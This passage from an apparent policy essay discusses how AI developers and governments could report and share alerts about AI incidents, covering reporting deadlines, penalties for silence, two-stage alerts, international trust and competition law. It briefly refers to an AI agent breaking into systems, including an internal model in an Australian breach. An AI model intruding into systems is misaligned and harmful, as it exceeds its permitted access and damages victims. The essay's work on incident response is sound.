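In GIFCT's cases, the attacker is an outsider and his footage is public. Companies may be embarrassed that he used their services, but they mostly want the same result. If one keeps quiet, another will probably find the video. After an AI agent breaks into a system, the developer may be the only one who knows, and its own warning could become evidence against it. OpenAI's legal disputes over the Tumbler Ridge attack show how much such disclosures can hurt a company.

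The strongest objection to borrowing the model is therefore that companies will stay silent when it matters most. Australia's response includes plans for a regulator that could punish companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, and may also reward companies that speak up. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review but hasn't published the review's findings.

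Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) recommends that the government consider requiring AI incidents to be reported within a fixed time, including cases where a model misbehaves without breaking into anything. It also recommends exploring protections for developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses, and cites Australia's existing "Limited Use" protections, which restrict how agencies may use what companies tell them about a cyber incident. It further recommends that officials consider a crime of "failure to prevent" for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

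These measures can work together if the protection covers the warning but not the conduct it describes. Prosecutors couldn't use the alert in court, but they could still prove a break-in from the victim's records. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers includes a milder form of this protection. Zhang and colleagues note that, under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

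The penalty for silence would have to be large. Suppose that reporting a breach would cost a company $50 million in claims, while staying silent would carry a one in ten chance of being caught and paying the same claims plus a fine. With these invented numbers, silence would be cheaper on average unless the fine exceeded $450 million. Better detection would lower the fine needed. If the chance of being caught were one in two, just over $50 million would be enough. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines can ever be large enough for such wealthy companies and wants their leaders to face criminal liability.

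Victims and employees should also be able to start an alert, because a system that relies only on the developer fails whenever the developer says nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that outsiders monitor AI systems through their public interfaces. Such monitoring could catch a fault in a product, but it would have missed the Australian breach, which involved an internal model.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. These statements are encouraging, but they are easy to make before anyone has written the deadlines and penalties. The companies would show more commitment by starting to meet a 24-hour deadline before the law requires one.

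### Alerts that contain dangerous knowledge

A warning about an AI model can help attackers as well as defenders, so leaking one does much more damage than leaking a video hash. If a company tells 40 others exactly how to make a chatbot explain a step in producing a biological weapon, any leak gives the method to people who couldn't have found it themselves.

Companies can reduce the danger by sending alerts in two stages. The first message could go widely and give only the kind of model, the kind of harm and the person to contact, perhaps with a request to search for certain accounts or increase monitoring. The technical details would go to the few companies with a comparable model, after the hub had checked who was asking. Anthropic and OpenAI followed a similar principle in their cryptography statement.

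But a company that receives only the first message can't be sure that it has fixed the fault, and the small companies left out of the second stage may have the weakest safeguards. The hub could offer to test their models and return only the result. It would then need technical staff and secure computers, which GIFCT's budget of about $3 million a year was never meant to cover. Government AI safety institutes, which already test models under agreements with some developers, seem better suited to that work.

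Wilkinson and colleagues want those institutes to have formal roles in a crisis, with rapid-response teams that can work across borders. They also suggest that companies share anonymised or combined reports when competition prevents them from sharing more. These reports are useful for studying trends, but an emergency team needs to know which system is at fault.

### Would rival states trust the hub?

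All five companies on GIFCT's Board in 2026 are American or belong to American companies. China would have reason to distrust an AI body with a similar board. It might suspect that an alert was a trick to make Chinese companies shut down a service, or that replying would reveal what Chinese models could do. The United States might distrust a Chinese hub for the same reasons.

Disputes over the cause could make this worse. Wilkinson and colleagues found that arguments about blame and the origins of COVID-19 prevented governments from seeing the pandemic as a shared threat. They argue that cooperation is more likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the harm would be unequal, and Chinese officials might not believe it was an accident.

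But countries can exchange alerts without sharing a hub. An AI hub could pass a warning to a Chinese counterpart through the United Nations, as GIFCT did with Russia after the Volgograd attack. China would not need a seat on the hub's board or access to any model. Chinese leaders have their own reasons to want such warnings. According to Zhang and colleagues, Xi Jinping called for AI early-warning and emergency-response systems in April 2025.

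In the first message, the sender should also request a step that would cause little disruption if the alert were false, such as checking records for connections from a particular address. A government can do that without trusting the sender. It would need far more proof before switching off a public service.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency lines between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and note that countries such as Singapore and Switzerland can provide neutral venues. They think joint response teams are most feasible among allies at first. Starting with allies seems sensible for teams, which need access to sensitive systems, but it would be a mistake for the contact list, because the countries that trust one another least have the most to lose from misreading an accident as an attack.

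### Competition law

AI companies may also worry that warning one another will look like collusion. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

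The suit is about the pace of development, so it offers little guidance on whether alerts are legal, but it could still delay one. If an engineer discovers a dangerous fault at night and has to wait for a lawyer before calling a rival company, the companies lose hours that an alert system is meant to save.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law for safety talks, whereas Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber represents businesses, and a survey of experts can't settle how a court would rule, but the answers suggest that guidance could be an alternative to a new law.

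GIFCT's rule that each company decides for itself is probably the best legal protection. Suppose company A tells company B that a certain request makes A's model reveal dangerous instructions, and suggests that B test its own model. B can then fix its model, restrict a feature or do nothing. The legal risk is much greater if A proposes that both companies withdraw the feature until Friday, because customers could then claim that two rivals had agreed to limit what they sold. Companies could lower the risk further by agreeing in advance on a standard alert form with no room for prices, customers or launch dates, and by keeping a record of every message.

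Wilkinson and colleagues call for protocols that are "competition-proof", though they admit the prospects are poor in the current political climate. They suggest presenting the protocols as apolitical and focused on gathering evidence and maintaining stability. Regulators could make that easier by publishing examples of messages they would and wouldn't investigate.

Letting each company decide separately would not be enough if all of them had to act at once. If five companies' models had a dangerous ability and only four companies restricted it, users could move to the fifth, so each company would have a commercial reason to wait for the others. A government order would then be safer than a private agreement, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal. The order would bind only companies under that government's authority, so other countries would have to receive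 the warning early enough to issue their own orders.
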